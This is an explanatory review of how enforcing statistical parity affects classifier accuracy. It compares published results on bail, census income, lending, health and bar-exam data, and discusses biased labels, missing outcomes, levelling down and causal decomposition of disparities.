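Equalizing the shares of white and Black people whom a model predicts to earn over $50,000 lowered its accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on US census data from 2018. Other published losses from imposing parity range from almost nothing to 16 points. The studies use different units and starting models, and some changed other things besides the disparity, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

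### Bail decisions in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured the downside of parity in terms of crime and detention. They fitted a logistic regression to records of 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. The model did not use race, but the cut-offs could differ by race. Every rule they compared had to detain 30% of defendants.

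The safest rule, a single risk cut-off for everyone, detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Requiring the rule to detain equal shares of both groups raises violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9%, and 17% of the people it detains would be released under the single cut-off. Both rules detain 300 of every 1,000 defendants, but the parity rule replaces about 51 higher-risk detainees with lower-risk ones.

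The groups' risk scores differ partly because Black defendants are more likely to have prior arrests. If the rule only has to detain equal shares of each group among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions, violent crime rises by 4% and 10% of the detainees are low-risk. All these figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data, with about 1,000 defendants in each test set.

### Adult and its successor

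*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) examined the origins of the Adult dataset, which more than 300 papers on fairness had used by then. The dataset's task is to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. In 1994, when the survey was done, that was the 76th percentile of individual incomes in the US, but the 88th percentile for Black people and the 89th for women. A standard logistic regression is right for 85% of people overall, but for 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women, because "under $50,000" is more often the correct answer for those two groups.

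Ding and colleagues rebuilt the Adult dataset from the original survey, which records exact incomes, and varied the income cut-off from $6,000 to $70,000. Parity reduced accuracy much more near $25,000, close to the median income at the time, than near $50,000. This is probably because the share of people above the cut-off differs more between groups near the median, so a method has to change more predictions. Results on Adult may therefore understate how much parity reduces accuracy in similar tasks with a less extreme cut-off.

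*Retiring Adult* also introduced ACSIncome and four other tasks based on newer census surveys. On the 2018 income data, an ordinary model (boosted decision trees) had an accuracy of 81.7% and a parity gap of 17.7 points between white and Black people. Separate cut-offs for each group reduced the gap to 0.3 points and accuracy to 79.2%. Another method, which transforms the data before training, did worse on both measures, with an accuracy of 78.7% and a gap of 16.6 points. Someone who tried only this method would conclude that even a small step towards parity greatly reduces accuracy.

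The trade-off varies widely by region, which the national figure does not show. When Ding and colleagues trained and adjusted a model separately in each state, parity reduced accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by close to 5 in others. A model adjusted in one state often violated parity in another. Results varied less over time. Models trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate by 2018, but their disparity hardly changed.

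### Lending, health and hiring

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested group cut-offs on eight tasks using the open-source toolkit Fairlearn. One task was to predict who would pass the bar exam from the records of 18,692 law students. For three types of model, the cut-offs reduced the gap between racial groups from 33–34 points to 1.0–1.4 points. Logistic regression lost 14.8 points of accuracy and boosted trees lost 15.9, but a random forest lost only 1.0.

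Most of the larger losses probably come from a change of objective rather than from parity. Narla's starting models used a cut-off of 1/2, while the adjusted models used cut-offs that maximize balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy among people with a good outcome and the accuracy among everyone else. If 90% of people pass an exam, one mistake about someone who fails counts as much as nine mistakes about people who pass. The adjusted models therefore predicted many more failures. Narla acknowledges that the losses include the effect of this change. The random forest may have avoided this effect because Narla chose the cut-offs on the training data, which the forest fits almost perfectly. Its scores there are close to 0 or 1, so the objective makes little difference.

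Narla's results for Lending Club, a US lending platform, show the same change. Boosted trees flagged borrowers in the lowest income quartile as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. After the adjustment the ratio was 0.97, but the model flagged about 40% of borrowers in every quartile, up from less than 4% and about twice the overall default rate of 20%.

Narla used a survey of 15,830 people to predict who needs a lot of medical care. Boosted trees had a racial gap of 9.2 points, which fell to 1.3, and the three models lost between 7.1 and 13.3 points of accuracy. Gaps are much wider on other health data. On Heritage Health, a set of insurance records, *FairContrast* (2025) reports an existing method with an accuracy of 81.7% and a gap of 57 points. The paper's new method was the most accurate at gaps between 30 and 50 points. We can infer little from results in this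 range about how much accuracy would be lost at parity, since accuracy usually falls faster as the gap closes.

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, studied 20,000 applications to an online lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. A logistic regression selected applicants from a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic subgroup at 0.67 times the rate of other applicants, and a neural network selected them at 0.58 times the rate. Reweighting the training cases raised this ratio to 0.85, above the four-fifths threshold, and lowered AUC by 1.1 points.

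AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays, so it doesn't depend on a cut-off. Moving the groups' cut-offs lowers accuracy but leaves the scores and their AUC unchanged, so there is no general way to convert a loss of AUC into a loss of accuracy. A ratio of 0.85 is also some way from parity. If the lender approved 80% of the other applicants, it would approve only 68% of the disadvantaged subgroup.

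The broadest recent test is by Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*. A tabular foundation model is a network trained in advance on many tables, which can then make predictions for a new table from labelled examples without further training. Theirs is also trained to hide a chosen attribute, and it isn't given that attribute for the people whose outcomes it predicts. They evaluated it on 120 tasks, combining five census questions, eight US states and three attributes (gender, age and race). Compared with the strongest ordinary model of this type, it reduced three disparity measures, including statistical parity, by 32–75%, and its accuracy was 2–11% lower in relative terms.

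In hiring, the outcome data may be misleading. Narla cites 2026 work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring records until the groups had equal base rates. Standard measures then indicated parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

### The results side by side

| Study | Data and groups | Model | Disparity before and after | Accuracy lost | AUC lost | Other cost |
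|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corbett-Davies and colleagues | Bail, Black and white defendants | Logistic regression, group cut-offs | 22 to 0 points | – | – | 9% more violent crime, 17% of detainees low-risk |
| Ding and colleagues | Income, white and Black people | Boosted trees, group cut-offs | 17.7 to 0.3 points | 2.5 points | – | – |
| Narla | Bar exam, race | Random forest, group cut-offs | 33.6 to 1.2 points | 1.0 point | – | – |
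| Narla | Bar exam, race | Logistic regression, group cut-offs | 32.9 to 1.0 points | 14.8 points | – | – |
| Narla | Medical care, race | Boosted trees, group cut-offs | 9.2 to 1.3 points | 7.1–13.3 points (range for three models) | – | – |
| Alcarva | Loans, disadvantaged subgroup and others | Reweighted training | Ratio 0.58–0.67 to 0.85 | – | 1.1 points | – |
| Kenfack and colleagues | 120 census tasks; gender, age or race | Foundation model, group-blind | Three measures 32–75% lower | – | – | Accuracy 2–11% lower in relative terms |

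The accuracy losses that Narla reports include the effect of changing the objective. The income result is the easiest to interpret, because it gives the same model's accuracy and gap before and after the adjustment, and the sample is very large.

### Is the trade-off negligible in practice?

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, argue that it often is. They studied four programmes that can help only a limited number of people or projects:

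- A county in Kansas offers mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
- San Jose inspects apartment buildings for serious safety violations.
- El Salvador's education ministry supports 10,000 students at risk of dropping out.
- A crowdfunding site for schools could assist 1,000 projects that may not reach their funding goal (a hypothetical programme based on real data).

The researchers trained many models for each programme on past data and tested them on later periods. They measured accuracy as precision, the share of selected cases that had the problem. They measured fairness as the ratio of the groups' recall, the share of people in need whom the programme reaches. Without adjustment, recall was at least 50% higher for the favoured group in a typical case, and in El Salvador the disparity reached 250%. Choosing how many people to select from each group largely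 removed these disparities, and precision changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any programme.

Adjusting every model in a large collection built on the Kansas data lowered precision by an average of 0.06 percentage points, which is less than one person in a list of 500. None of the differences in the four programmes was statistically significant. This alone wouldn't prove that there is no loss of accuracy, since a small study can miss a real difference, but the estimated differences were also small.

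Equal recall is a different requirement from statistical parity. Suppose 20% of one group and 10% of another need help, and a programme reaches 30% of those in need in each group with 60% precision. Recall is equal, but the programme selects 10% of the first group and 5% of the second. Parity would require further changes, and Rodolfa and colleagues did not measure how those would affect accuracy.

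Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, also used another fairness measure, equalized odds. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from the census, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. On each of the main datasets, they took the model with the most accurate scores and gave each racial group its own cut-offs. The resulting trade-off curve matched or beat all 1,000 models trained on that dataset, within the margin of error.

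The curves of Cruz and Hardt still show accuracy falling as the limit tightens, although some readers take their result as further evidence that fairness does not reduce accuracy. The result is about the choice of method. If a complicated method loses more accuracy than group cut-offs do, the extra loss is avoidable, at least on tabular data where good scores are available. They did not test images or text.

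Estimates of the size of the trade-off differ partly because they use different units. Suppose that under the safest bail rule, 100 of every 1,000 defendants go free and commit a violent crime. If a parity rule raises that number by 9%, 9 more defendants go free and commit one. Because both rules detain the same number of people, the parity rule also detains 9 more who would not have committed one. These 18 additional errors lower accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, which sounds much smaller than a 9% increase in violent crime.

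The same conversion makes small losses in the policy programmes look even smaller. El Salvador's ministry chooses 10,000 of about 300,000 students. Losing one percentage point of precision means that 100 students who would have dropped out don't get support, and 100 others get it without needing it. These 200 errors lower accuracy across all students by only 0.07 percentage points. Whether a loss is negligible depends on how the errors affect people, which accuracy doesn't measure.

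But results differ even when the unit, task and method are the same. Accuracy falls by 5 points in some US states and by less than 1 point in others.

### Why the cost varies

The further apart the groups' score distributions are, the more a model has to change to reach parity. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) reports that parity between men and women improved substantially without a material loss of performance in loan data where the two groups had similar default rates and credit score distributions. The gap in outcomes between men and women is 19.5 points in Adult, 14.1 in COMPAS, 11.9 in the medical survey and 7.5 in German Credit, according to *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (2026). If outcomes were perfectly predictable, exact parity would lower accuracy by at most half of each gap, or 9.7 points in Adult and 3.7 in German Credit.

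The size of the violation also depends on which groups are compared. When Cruz and Hardt compared four racial groups on ACSIncome, the most accurate model violated equalized odds by 38 points. With only the two largest groups, white and Black people, the violation was 16 points.

How predictable the outcome is sets another limit. Giving everyone the same prediction always satisfies parity, so parity can never cost more than a model's advantage over the better of the two constant predictions. The accuracies that Ding and colleagues report for their five census tasks give these limits:

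| Task | Constant prediction | Boosted trees | Most that parity can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same address as a year ago | 73.6% | 75.7% | 2.1 points |
| Public health insurance | 70.2% | 78.5% | 8.3 points |
| Commute over 20 minutes | 56.3% | 65.0% | 8.7 points |
| Income over $50,000 | 63.1% | 79.7% | 16.6 points |
| Employed | 56.7% | 78.5% | 21.8 points |

A small loss of accuracy on the first task would be weak evidence that parity generally requires only a small loss, because the model has little accuracy to lose. Most law students in Narla's data pass the bar exam, so predicting a pass for everyone would also have reached parity, with a loss much smaller than 15 points.

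Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the policy programmes may have lost so little precision because many people near the cut-off needed help. When the list is short, the cut-off is high, and replacing a person just above it in one group with a person just below it in another barely changes the share of selected people who need help. They expect larger losses in programmes with more places, where equalizing recall may require moving the cut-offs further, and in cases where the features predict the outcome much better for one group than for another. Their study does not directly test either explanation.

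Small groups have little effect on overall accuracy, but they can dominate the measured gap. Narla's COMPAS test set contains 1,235 defendants, of whom seven are Asian and one is Native American. For logistic regression, the largest gap between any two groups seemed to rise from 54.5 to 71.4 points after the adjustment, but among groups with at least 30 people, it fell from 38.5 to 18.7 points. The adjustment reduced the gap among these larger groups for all three models.

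When a model is already close to parity, adjusting its cut-offs can widen the gap, because the error in estimating them can outweigh the correction. In Narla's data on farm loans, the gap between types of business rose from 0.9 to 3.1 points with boosted trees. Across all tasks, the gap started below 5 points in four cases, and the adjustment increased it in three of them.

Finally, a group-aware model and a group-blind one can start at different distances from parity. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) examines a financial technology company whose risk score ignores race and gender. At the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women slightly less often than men. A score that used race and gender would correct these errors but raise interest rates for Black borrowers. The more accurate model would therefore start further from parity in interest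 rates, and the measured loss of accuracy from closing the gap could be larger even if the final result were better.

In theory, a group-blind model loses more accuracy than a group-aware one for the same reduction in disparity. In the earlier loan example, exact parity lowered accuracy by 8.75 points with a group-blind model and by 1.25 with a group-aware one. None of the studies in the main table measured this difference by running both kinds of model on the same data. Comparing the losses that Kenfack and colleagues report with those from the group-aware studies wouldn't measure it either, because the tasks, models and units differ.

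### Real costs and poor comparisons

Xian and colleagues point out that part of a measured loss in accuracy may come from the algorithm rather than from parity itself. Comparing the measured loss with the theoretical upper limit can reveal some of this additional loss. With two groups, parity reduces accuracy by at most the smaller group's share times the gap, which is never more than half the gap. The limit of half the gap also applies with more than two groups.

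In Narla's medical data, the largest starting gap is 9.2 points, so parity can explain at most 4.6 points of lost accuracy. The smallest reported loss is 7.1 points, so at least 2.5 points of each loss must have come from something else, most likely the switch to balanced accuracy. Measuring the loss from parity alone would require a model that maximizes balanced accuracy without a parity limit, whose balanced accuracy could then be compared with that of the model with the limit.

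Even the census result may include an avoidable loss of accuracy. Black people make up about an eighth of the US population. If their share of the sample is similar, closing the 17.7-point gap should reduce accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points, but Ding and colleagues measured a loss of 2.5. The difference would mean that either the adjustment was not the most accurate one available or it also changed decisions about other racial groups.

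A weak starting model causes the opposite mistake. Alcarva trained another model with an adversarial method, which reached an AUC of 0.765 and a selection-rate ratio of 0.84. This model is fairer than the logistic regression and its AUC is 3.1 points higher (0.765 versus 0.734), but its AUC is 2.7 points lower than the ordinary neural network's (0.792). The comparison with logistic regression hides the loss in AUC from enforcing parity because it also includes the gain from switching to a more powerful model. Likewise, one version of the model by Kenfack and colleagues beats ordinary logistic regression on accuracy and all three disparity measures, but it is less accurate than the best foundation models.

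Kenfack and colleagues built their method on a small network, so part of its shortfall from the best foundation model may come from size rather than the fairness components. They therefore also trained a network of the same design on the same data without those components, which is the right baseline for measuring how much they reduce accuracy.

The area a model covers can have a similar effect. Ding and colleagues found that separate models for each state had an accuracy of 82.8% without a parity requirement and 80.2% when they reached parity, a loss of 2.6 points. Comparing the state models at parity with the ordinary national model, which had an accuracy of 81.7%, shows a loss of only 1.5 points, because training by state had raised accuracy by 1.1 points.

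Cruz and Hardt propose a method called unprocessing for cases where no suitable starting model exists. The analyst keeps the fairness-trained model's scores and chooses new cut-offs for each group on validation data, optimizing only for accuracy. This produces an unconstrained model. They developed the procedure for equalized odds, but the same steps work for statistical parity.

A model trained with a fairness method can be more accurate than an ordinary one even though closing the gap raised its error. Suppose an ordinary model has an error of 20% and a gap of 18 points, and a model from a new fairness method has an error of 19.5% and a gap of 2 points. If unprocessing the new model gives an error of 17% and a gap of 17 points, its scores were better than the ordinary model's, and closing most of the gap raised its error by 2.5 points. On three of Cruz and Hardt's five main census datasets,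 the model with the best unprocessed accuracy came from a fairness method. They suggest that extra computing time may be one reason some of these methods produced better models. The reductions method, for example, took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees.

Unprocessing can't recover information that training has removed from the scores. Kenfack and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict the outcome. Its AUC was 0.834 when it used each person's original features and 0.805 when it used their network's internal representation, trained under a moderate fairness penalty. New cut-offs wouldn't restore that difference, so for a model of this kind, unprocessing underestimates the loss of accuracy. A separately trained model without the penalty is a better comparison.

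## When the measured cost misleads

All the accuracy losses in the previous section were measured by comparing predictions with recorded outcomes. If the records make one group look worse than it is, imposing parity can raise the measured error while lowering the true error.

### Wrong labels in the loan example

Suppose the lender's collections staff wrongly recorded many late payers in group 0 as defaulters, so everyone in that group has a repayment probability 0.2 higher than the records imply. The true scores of both groups are then spread evenly between 0.2 and 1. The lender doesn't know about the error and chooses cut-offs from the records.

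| Rule | Cut-offs on recorded scores (group 1, group 0) | Selection rates | Error against the records | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on the records | 0.5, 0.5 | 62.5%, 37.5% | 28.75% | 31.25% |
| Most accurate on the records with parity | 0.6, 0.4 | 50%, 50% | 30.00% | 30.00% |
| Parity with group 1's cut-off unchanged | 0.5, 0.3 | 62.5%, 62.5% | 31.25% | 28.75% |

Parity raises true accuracy by 1.25 points, although it lowers recorded accuracy by the same amount. The third rule has the lowest true error because both of its cut-offs correspond to a true score of 0.5. But it also has the highest recorded error, so a lender who looks for the lowest recorded error under parity will not choose it.

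If the records understate group 0's true chances by b, switching from the first rule to the second changes the true error by 1.25 − 12.5b percentage points. Parity therefore reduces the true error only if b is greater than 0.1, half the recorded difference in base rates.

### Tests with two sets of labels

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, object that researchers cite biased labels as a reason to build fairer models and then use the same labels to test them. They wanted data with both biased and unbiased labels, so they had to simulate it. They generated some datasets from scratch. For others, they took the COMPAS records, treated recorded reoffending as the truth and added biased labels.

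Their main assumption is that the true outcome doesn't depend on group membership, a view known as "we're all equal". The COMPAS records violate it, so they also drew a test sample in which it holds. In that sample, the models trained for parity were sometimes less accurate than an ordinary model when judged against the biased labels. They were more accurate when judged against the unbiased labels, and their advantage grew with label bias. On the COMPAS data that violated the assumption, parity reduced accuracy when there was little label bias and increased it when there was a lot, as in the loan example.

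Wick and colleagues argue that a model with parity isn't guaranteed to be more accurate when the truth satisfies parity, because a random classifier also satisfies parity. This is their reply to the objection that the result is circular because such a model has an obvious advantage.

*ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, found the same reversal in real data on school performance with both biased and unbiased labels. As fairness increased, accuracy fell on the biased labels and rose on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best results on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. This is only one dataset, so we don't know how common the reversal is.

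A second experiment by Wick and colleagues added selection bias, by making good outcomes in the disadvantaged group rarer in the training data than in the population. The ordinary model then selected too few people from that group. Two methods that enforced parity using the training data overcorrected and selected too many. A third method, which calculated selection rates on a separate, representative, unlabeled sample, stayed close to parity and was more accurate than the ordinary model. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines these experiments and finds instead that reweighting, one of the two methods that overcorrected, does correct selection bias but not label bias.

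### When a fairness constraint recovers the best rule

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, ask when a learner with a fairness constraint would find the truly best rule from biased records. They assume that this rule approves the same share of both groups and that, in each group, it is wrong about a share e of the people it approves and the same share of those it refuses. The groups therefore have equal base rates. The records of the disadvantaged group omit some people with good outcomes, mislabel some good outcomes as bad, or both.

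Such records can badly mislead an ordinary learner. Suppose two thirds of the people the best rule approves would repay, but the records omit two thirds of the repayers in the disadvantaged group. In the records, defaulters then outnumber repayers by three to two even among that group's best applicants, so the learner rejects the whole group.

Equal opportunity, which requires approving the same share of repayers in each group, prevents this. To refuse everyone in the disadvantaged group, the learner would also have to refuse everyone in the other group, where the records are correct and the error would be large. The best rule still satisfies the constraint, because the records lose repayers at random. Blum and Stangl prove that if the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population and e is below 1/3, the learner recovers the best rule however strong these biases are, unless the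 records lose or mislabel every repayer.

They conclude that parity works differently. In their example, the best rule makes no errors and approves half of each group, but the records omit half of the disadvantaged group's repayers. In the remaining records, the rule approves only a third of that group, so it appears to violate parity.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, are more optimistic and give exact conditions under which parity does recover the best rule. Blum and Stangl's example meets those conditions. The two results are compatible only if their selection rates come from different data. The best rule violates parity in the incomplete records but approves half of each group among all applicants. A lender should therefore calculate selection rates on all applicants, which doesn't require knowing their outcomes.

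If the records are complete but contain wrong labels, this difficulty disappears, because changing a label doesn't remove anyone from the data. Let r be the disadvantaged group's share of the population and ν the share of its good outcomes that the records label as bad. Sharma and Deshpande's conditions then simplify to

1 − 2e > 2rν(1 − e).

If the groups are equal in size and e = 0.2, parity recovers the best rule as long as fewer than three quarters of the good outcomes are mislabeled in the records.

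These guarantees depend on everyone's true score being either e or 1 − e, with no borderline cases, so that any cut-off between the two leads to the same decisions. In the loan example, the scores are spread evenly, and the parity rule with the lowest recorded error has a true error of 30%, not 28.75%. For equal opportunity, Sharma and Deshpande extend the result to other score distributions by letting the model abstain on people with middling scores, whom a lender could review manually.

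### Why the type of bias matters

The records alone rarely reveal whether they are biased. Blum and Stangl give an example in which even the base rate looks right. Of 400 people in the disadvantaged group, 100 would repay. The records omit 200 of the 300 who would default and label 50 of the 100 repayers as defaulters. They then show 50 repayers among 200 people, which is the correct base rate of 25%. Reweighting the data to match the other group's base rate therefore leaves the data unchanged.

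In the loan example, if the lender assumes a bias that doesn't exist, parity really does reduce accuracy by 1.25 points. If the records make group 0 look better than it is, the true loss is larger than the measured one. Wick and colleagues leave it to practitioners to judge whether the assumption that "we're all equal" is reasonable for their data.

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, consider a different fault, in which the labels are correct but the features distinguish good from bad outcomes less clearly in the disadvantaged group. In their example, half of each group is qualified, and qualified people in both groups have an average exam score of 4. Unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group. The standard deviation is 1 in each case.

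The most accurate cut-offs are 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. They reject 2.3% and 6.7% of qualified people, respectively. Lowering the disadvantaged group's cut-off to 2 equalizes these rates but raises that group's overall error from 6.7% to 9.1%. Dutta and colleagues prove that there is always an "ideal" distribution of the data under which the fair rule is also the most accurate. In this example, unqualified people in the disadvantaged group would also average 0 under the ideal distribution, and the fair rule's error for that group would be 2.3%.

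The theorem proves only that such a distribution exists mathematically, not that it describes the real population, and Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't unique. They also focus on equal opportunity, although they expect the idea to extend to parity. In this example, the most accurate cut-offs select half of each group, so they already satisfy parity. Equalizing the groups' rejection rates for qualified people raises the disadvantaged group's selection rate to 57%, creating a disparity of 7 percentage points.

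Their more practical result is that a new feature makes the two outcomes easier to tell apart in a group exactly when it carries information about the outcome that the existing features lack. In their example, adding the second feature reduces the lowest error in the disadvantaged group from 6.7% to 5.7%.

### Outcomes known only for people who were selected

A lender learns whether people repay only if it approves them. Suppose the lender in the loan example has always approved applicants with scores above 0.5. Everyone with a known outcome has a score above 0.5, so the most accurate rule for these people is to approve them all. The measured disparity is zero and parity appears to require no loss of accuracy, even though the disparity among all applicants is 25 points.

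Treating everyone the lender refused as a defaulter misleads in a different way, because approving anyone in group 0 with a score below 0.5 then looks like a certain mistake. Raising group 1's cut-off to 0.7, so that the lender approves 37.5% of each group, then achieves parity with the least added error. This raises the error by 2.5 points, twice the true minimum, and no one in group 0 gets an additional loan.

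The actual parity rule approves people in group 0 with scores between 0.4 and 0.5. They make up 6.25% of all applicants, and the lender has no outcomes for any of them. Parity would lower the error by 5.6 points if they all repaid and raise it by 6.9 points if they all defaulted. Any more precise estimate relies on assumptions about these people. The weighting method of Liu, Molinari and Velez doesn't work here, because the lender has never approved anyone like these applicants. A more direct solution is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the lender would otherwise refuse and see who repays.

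Criminal records have a related problem. Wick and colleagues point out that the COMPAS data cover only two years of reoffending and list people whose new crimes went undetected as not having reoffended.

### Populations that change after deployment

A trade-off curve describes the population its data came from, and using the model can change that population. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, give the example of police who patrol areas with high predicted risk and so collect more data there. People may also change their behaviour to get a better prediction, and organizations may use a model in places where it wasn't trained.

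Suppose the probability of repaying rises by 0.1 for everyone in group 0, and the lender keeps its parity cut-offs of 0.4 for group 0 and 0.6 for group 1. It now approves 62.5% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, so the rule no longer satisfies parity, yet its error rate is still 1.25 percentage points higher than that of the most accurate rule. Changing the cut-offs to 0.45 for group 0 and 0.55 for group 1 would restore parity and reduce the loss of accuracy to 0.31 points.

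Making a model's accuracy more stable can make the model less fair. Singh and colleagues simulated clinics that predict flu from temperature, exposure risk and age group. The clinics differ in how well they measure temperature and in their patients' ages. A model using all three features became less accurate as the new clinics grew more different from the original one. Leaving out temperature kept accuracy stable but increased violations of equalized odds between age groups. Leaving out temperature and training with a fairness constraint kept accuracy high and violations low. Singh and colleagues didn't measure statistical parity in this example, but it is also sensitive to changes in the applicant pool.

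Errors can also build up if the lender regularly retrains the model on its own records. Sharma and Deshpande model this as the same bias acting repeatedly. If each round mislabels 20% of the remaining good outcomes in a group, a person in that group with a true score of 0.9 has a recorded score of 0.72 after one round, 0.58 after two and 0.46 after three. A cut-off of 0.5 would exclude this person after the third round.

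### Levelling down and minimum rates

We can't tell from a disparity of zero which group's selection rate changed. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, criticize "levelling down", which means making a better-off group worse off when this isn't necessary to help anyone else. They traced the trade-off curve on the Adult data and plotted the selection rates for men and women at each point. As they tightened the parity limit, the men's rate fell steadily. They plotted results for the training data because they found the test data too noisy for a clear plot.

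This happens because the most accurate rule changes borderline decisions in both groups. In the loan example, half of the people whose decisions change are group 1 members who lose a loan.

Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose a minimum rate constraint, such as requiring the lender to approve at least 50% of every group. Lowering a group's rate never helps satisfy this constraint. On the Adult dataset, raising the minimum increased the women's selection rate until it matched the men's, after which both rose together.

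They acknowledge that this usually reduces accuracy more for the same disparity, and they plot the accuracy of both approaches on Adult. The loan example shows how large the difference can be:

| Rule | Selection rates (group 1, group 0) | Disparity | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity limit of 12.5 points | 56.25%, 43.75% | 12.5 points | 0.31 points |
| Minimum rate of 50% | 62.5%, 50% | 12.5 points | 0.63 points |
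| Exact parity | 50%, 50% | 0 | 1.25 points |
| Minimum rate of 62.5% | 62.5%, 62.5% | 0 | 2.50 points |

The minimum rate of 50% gives group 0 as many loans as exact parity does, with half the loss of accuracy. A lender who cares about group 0's access to credit might prefer the minimum rate, even though a disparity remains.

Raising the minimum to 62.5% requires 125 more loans per 1,000 applicants. If the records are correct, 75 of these 125 borrowers will default, which may harm them as well as the lender. If the records understate group 0's chances of repaying by 0.2, only 50 will default. If the lender has money for only 500 loans in total, it can raise group 0's approval rate only by lowering group 1's.

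Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be justified for scarce goods, such as university places, or to remove an entrenched advantage. They find it hardest to justify in cases like cancer screening, where missing more cancers in one group doesn't help the other.

### Careless selection within a group

Parity limits how many people a lender selects from each group, but not which ones. Suppose the lender approves the best half of group 1 and a random half of group 0. The disparity is zero, but only 40% of group 0's borrowers repay, compared with 80% of group 1's. With a cut-off of 0.4 for group 0, 60% of its borrowers would have repaid. Someone who later sees these results might conclude that lending to group 0 was a mistake, when the mistake was selecting its borrowers at random.

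The error in group 0 is 50% instead of 30%, but the overall error can hide this if the group is small.

### Whether parity is the right target

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object that parity rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ. They argue that predicting what will actually happen can hardly count as discrimination. Their alternatives, equal opportunity and equalized odds, always allow a perfect predictor and become easier to satisfy as predictions improve.

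The objection to parity is strongest when the outcome is well measured and the difference between the groups isn't caused by unfair treatment. Breast cancer is much more common in women than in men, so sending equal shares of both for treatment would harm patients. Bargh and colleagues advise examining base rates before enforcing parity, but the size of a difference in base rates doesn't show what caused it.

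One argument for parity despite unequal recorded base rates is that the records are wrong, in which case parity may improve accuracy measured against the true outcomes. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider parity suitable when past data probably reflect prejudice and there is no agreed truth to compare predictions with, as in hiring, lending and access to education. They recommend equal opportunity for problems such as cancer screening, where the truth is agreed and missed cases cause most of the harm.

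The other argument is that the records are right but the causes are unjust. Group 0 may repay less often because its members earn less as a result of discrimination. In that case, parity does increase the lender's errors. Its defenders have to argue that the benefit is worth the extra errors, and perhaps that someone other than the lender should pay for them. Evidence that the labels are biased doesn't support this argument, which starts from the premise that the labels are correct.

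Cooper, Abrams and Na (2021) argue in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* that setting fairness against accuracy is a choice researchers make, and that it depends on assumptions they seldom examine. Two of these are that mathematical equality can represent fairness and that one can measure accuracy and fairness without considering history. They want researchers to state such assumptions first, and they think the trade-off formulation itself should be reconsidered.

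They also question whether collecting more data about marginalized people is a reasonable way to ease the trade-off. Dutta and colleagues, who recommend collecting more features, reply that job and loan applicants often want the chance to provide more information, and that organizations can collect it from every group.

This criticism applies to calling the lowest error at each level of disparity "the cost of fairness", because doing so assumes that the labels record what the decision-maker should care about. The mathematics of the curve still holds, since the labels, the population and the disparity measure determine that error.

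### Splitting the disparity by cause

Causal analysis offers a middle way between removing the whole disparity and accepting it. It divides the disparity into three parts:

- The direct part is the effect of group membership itself, with all other features held fixed.
- The indirect part comes from features that group membership influences, such as income.
- The third part comes from common causes, such as a region where both the group and unemployment are more common.

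Suppose that if group 0 had the same incomes as group 1, its approval rate would rise from 37.5% to 52.5%. Income then accounts for 15 points of the 25-point gap, and other causes, such as postcode, account for 10. A lender who considers income a legitimate reason would aim to remove only those 10 points. According to the trade-off function, reducing the gap to 15 points lowers accuracy by at least 0.2 points, compared with 1.25 for exact parity. The actual loss may be larger, because the most accurate way to narrow the gap may not remove the influence of postcode.

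Such a split depends on a causal model that the data can't fully confirm. The influence of an unrecorded common cause may be mistaken for an effect of income, and if income and postcode interact, their shares depend on which one the analyst changes first. Even a correct split doesn't settle which parts are unjust. If employers pay group 0 less for the same work, the part that runs through income may be the most unjust.

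### Checks for each problem

| Possible problem | Check |
|---|---|
| Biased labels | Have people who don't know the applicants' groups re-examine a random sample of cases, and measure the error against the corrected labels. Work out how large a bias would reverse the conclusion. |
| Unrepresentative records | Compare the records with the full list of applicants, by group and by feature. Matching base rates are not sufficient. |
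| Less informative features | Compare how well the scores separate good and bad outcomes in each group, then test whether a new feature helps. |
| Missing outcomes | Count the known outcomes on both sides of each proposed cut-off. Recalculate the loss of accuracy as if all the missing outcomes were good, then as if all were bad. |
| A changed population | Recalculate selection rates on new applicants at regular intervals, and measure the error again when their outcomes are known. |
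| Levelling down | Report each group's selection rate before and after the adjustment, along with the total number of people selected. |
| Careless selection | Report each group's error and the share of selected people with a good outcome. Check that the scores used for selection rank people equally well in both groups. |
| An unsuitable target | Write down which causes of the disparity are acceptable and why. Then compare selection rates among people who are alike in those respects. |

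## Choosing a point on the curve and challenging a model with it

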